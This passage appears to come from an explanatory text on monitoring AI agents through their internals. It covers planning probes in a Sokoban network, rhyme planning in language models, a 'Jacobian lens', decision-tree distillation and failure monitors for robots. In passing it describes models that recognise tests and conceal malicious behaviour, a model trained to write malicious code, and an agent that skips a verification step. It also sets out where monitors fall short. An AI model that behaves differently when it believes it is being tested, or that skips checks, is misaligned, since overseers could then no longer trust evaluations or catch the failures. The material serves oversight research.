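If the text is unreliable, a researcher can try to read the plan from the model's internal computation. The clearest success so far involves a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure.

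Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that such a network might track, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". To test this, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one of these values from the network's activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it has little capacity to work out the answer by itself.

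The probes predicted the network's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one as it kept computing. When they made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate, as they would if the network used the time to improve its plan.

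A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers next changed the activations. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same goal. Left alone, the network took the short one. They then added the probe's own vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long one:

new activation = old activation + probe vector

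If the network uses this information to plan, it should now solve the puzzle by the long route. The table shows how often it did so in 200 puzzles of each kind, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers changed. The random vectors were about the same size as the probes' vectors.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
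| Player's route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random ones, so the representations influence the route. But in five of the six comparisons, random vectors also had the intended effect in roughly a third of cases, and their success varied widely between vectors. Disturbing the network near the short route is sometimes enough to make it take another one. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the box's route in layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded in 81% of cases and random vectors in 4%.

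The researchers had advantages that an operator of the migration agent would lack. The network's activations are arranged in the same 8-by-8 grid as the Sokoban board, so they knew where to look for each square. They also knew what to look for. Training a probe for "intends to skip S3" would require many labelled runs in which the agent did and didn't skip the check, and the probe could miss the same intention in a different kind of task. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other networks and one other game, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

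### Rhymes that a language model chooses in advance

Language models do something similar on a small scale when they write rhyming verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, ends in "rabbit". A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept, and features for possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

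When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added the concept "green" there, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In both cases the earlier words changed to suit the ending, so the chosen ending had shaped the whole line. The same intervention at other positions had no such effect.

Other models don't necessarily work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three, and more accurately in larger models. But when the researchers replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. In the other models, a supervisor using a probe would have read a "plan" that had no effect on the result. *What's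 the plan?* reports more success with steering, which changed the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models, so the finding may depend partly on the method.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple sentences. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. A few words are also a very short horizon for an agent. The rhyme results don't show that a model holds a plan for a five-step migration in its activations, and it may not need to, since the steps are written in its context.

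### Words that a model is ready to say

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so researchers have to guess in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't require this guess. For any set of activations, it lists the words that those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

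The lens relies on a derivative. If a researcher changes an activation slightly in some layer, the change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final one. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over a thousand text samples:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations in layer ℓ, and h_final is the list in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. Multiplying the activations in layer ℓ by J_ℓ estimates their effect on the last layer, and the model's ordinary output step turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. The averaging separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce when it has those activations from the words it produces in one context.

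The lists often contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When a model read search results containing hidden instructions, the lens showed that the model had recognized an attack. The lens found "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

Several interventions showed that these representations affect behaviour:

- When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them as a group, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.
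- Some models had registered that they were in a test, with words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the list. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the models had otherwise concealed.
- The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Removing the representations that the training had added largely reversed the improvement.

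The second result matters to anyone who tests an agent on a practice copy of a database. An agent that recognizes the copy as a test may be more careful with it than with the real database, and the difference might not appear in the text it writes.

For the migration, a monitor could apply the lens just before S4 and look for words such as "missing" or "skip". Finding one would be a good reason to rerun the search for missing customers, but finding none would prove little. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It is built around concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers, and covers only a small part of what the model represents. A model could also skip S3 out of habit, without any thought about it that the lens could detect. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't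 see the activations, so it would have to rely on the developer to run the monitor.

### Replacing the network with a readable program

The third approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the network, instead of reading the network itself. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. A person can follow any decision from top to bottom, and software can check the whole tree.

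The obvious way to train the tree is to record the network at work and fit the tree to its actions. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, which lead to situations that the network never got into and the recording doesn't cover. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

1. The current tree acts, and the software records the situations it gets into.
2. The network supplies the action that it would have taken in each one.
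3. The software gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. It trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far.

The weight of a situation s is:

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected result if the network chooses the action, and min Q(s, a) is the expected result of the worst available action. In an invented example, an agent can read either of two log files first, with values of 0.90 and 0.89, a difference of 0.01. Deleting the old table too early would lower the value from 0.90 to 0.10, a difference of 0.80. The decision about the table therefore gets 80 times the weight, and the tree's limited number of tests go to the decisions where the choice of action affects the result most.

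On small problems, the trees performed about as well as the networks and, unlike the networks, allowed proofs about their behavior. The researchers proved that one tree would never lose a simplified version of the game Pong, and that another would keep a pole balanced on a cart. But instead of a camera image, the trees received a few numbers that someone had already chosen as relevant, such as the position of the ball.

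In the same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues published a related method called programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning. It searches for a short program, in a form that a person specifies, whose actions resemble those of a trained network. In a car-racing simulator, the programs drove more smoothly than the networks. They also had slower lap times but adapted better to unfamiliar tracks, because a simple program can't exploit every detail of a familiar track. In 2021, Dweep Trivedi and colleagues published LEAPS, which doesn't need a trained network to imitate. It learns a compact representation of many programs and searches it for one that earns a high reward. They tested it on tasks in a small grid world where a robot picks up and puts down markers.

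An operator can read a tree to learn exactly what the system will do only if the tree itself makes the decisions, and using it in place of the network may reduce performance. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is only an approximation. A tree that agrees with the network on 99% of 10,000 decisions disagrees on 100 of them, and those are likely to be unusual cases, where an operator most needs to know what the network will do.

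No one could turn a whole language model into a readable tree, because its input can be any text. Researchers have instead had the model write a program for one task at a time. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into code and an ordinary interpreter computes the answer. The code is faithful by construction because it produces the answer. The method only works for problems that can be expressed in code, and it doesn't explain why the model chose that code. Similarly, the tool-calling programs in *ControlScope* show which files the agent will open, but not why it chose to read them one at a time.

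### Robots that write down their next subtask

The fourth approach lets the learned policy keep choosing the actions but has it produce language at an intermediate step. This is common in robotics, where the final output is a stream of motor commands from which a person can learn almost nothing. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems. Many use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

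In a split system, a planner looks at the scene and writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the cup". A motor policy turns this text and the camera images into movements. The planner then looks at the scene again and writes the next subtask. The two parts may be separate networks or two stages of one network. RT-H and π0.5 work this way, using descriptions of motions or subtasks to guide the actions that follow.

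The subtask is more likely than an explanation to be a cause of the robot's action, because the motor policy receives it as input before acting. An observer can read what the robot is attempting and object before the arm moves if, for example, the planner writes "put the knife in the drawer" while a child's hand is there. But the text may have little effect on the motor policy. If nearly every training example with a cup on a table showed a robot picking it up, the policy may pick up the cup whatever the subtask is. A developer can test this by keeping the scene the same and changing the text to "push the cup to the left".

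Most of what happens during a subtask remains hidden. "Pick up the cup" doesn't specify which of two cups to pick up, how hard to grip it or what path the arm should take past a glass. It also doesn't explain why the planner chose that subtask, and the planner is usually a language model, which brings all the problems of language-model reasoning text. Some systems make the intermediate step more detailed. Qin and colleagues describe ECoT, which adds the locations of objects and of the robot's hand, and CoT-VLA, which generates a picture of how the scene should look after the movement. Monitoring software can compare that picture with the camera image afterwards. But more detail takes longer to generate, and writing a paragraph before every movement would delay a robot arm too much.

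Detecting failures matters because motor policies still fail often. Qin and colleagues cite results on 42 simulated manipulation tasks, where the best trained policy in the comparison succeeded 19% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 7%. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot directly without training for these tasks, succeeded 22% of the time. Qin and colleagues add that vision-language-action models can't consistently track their own progress or recover from mistakes without help from a larger system.

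Detecting failures and retrying can make a policy more likely to complete a long job. Suppose a job has five subtasks and the motor policy succeeds at each 90% of the time. It then completes the whole job 59% of the time. If a monitor detects 80% of the failures and a second attempt also works 90% of the time, each subtask succeeds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 97%, of cases, and the whole job in 87%. This assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms and that a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged, which would not hold if, for example, the attempt broke a cup.

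The simplest check is a time limit on each subtask. A more informative one is a success detector, a separate model that uses the camera image to classify, for example, whether the robot is holding a cup. In 2022, Wenlong Huang and colleagues described Inner Monologue, a system that feeds these results back to a language planner so that it can order another attempt. Without this feedback, the planner would write "put the cup on the shelf" whether or not the robot was holding the cup.

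A monitor can also watch the movements the policy proposes. Many motor policies predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues presented Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether these overlapping predictions agree. If one prediction moves the arm left and the next moves it right over the same half-second, the policy is probably in a situation it can't handle. This check catches erratic behaviour but not a robot that consistently reaches for the wrong object, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress on the task.

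A success detector that relies on images can make the same mistake as the motor policy, for instance if a transparent cup is hard for both to detect. A pressure sensor in the fingers doesn't depend on either network's view of the scene. If it reads zero after "pick up the cup", the hand is empty, and the controller can withhold the next subtask regardless of what the planner has written.
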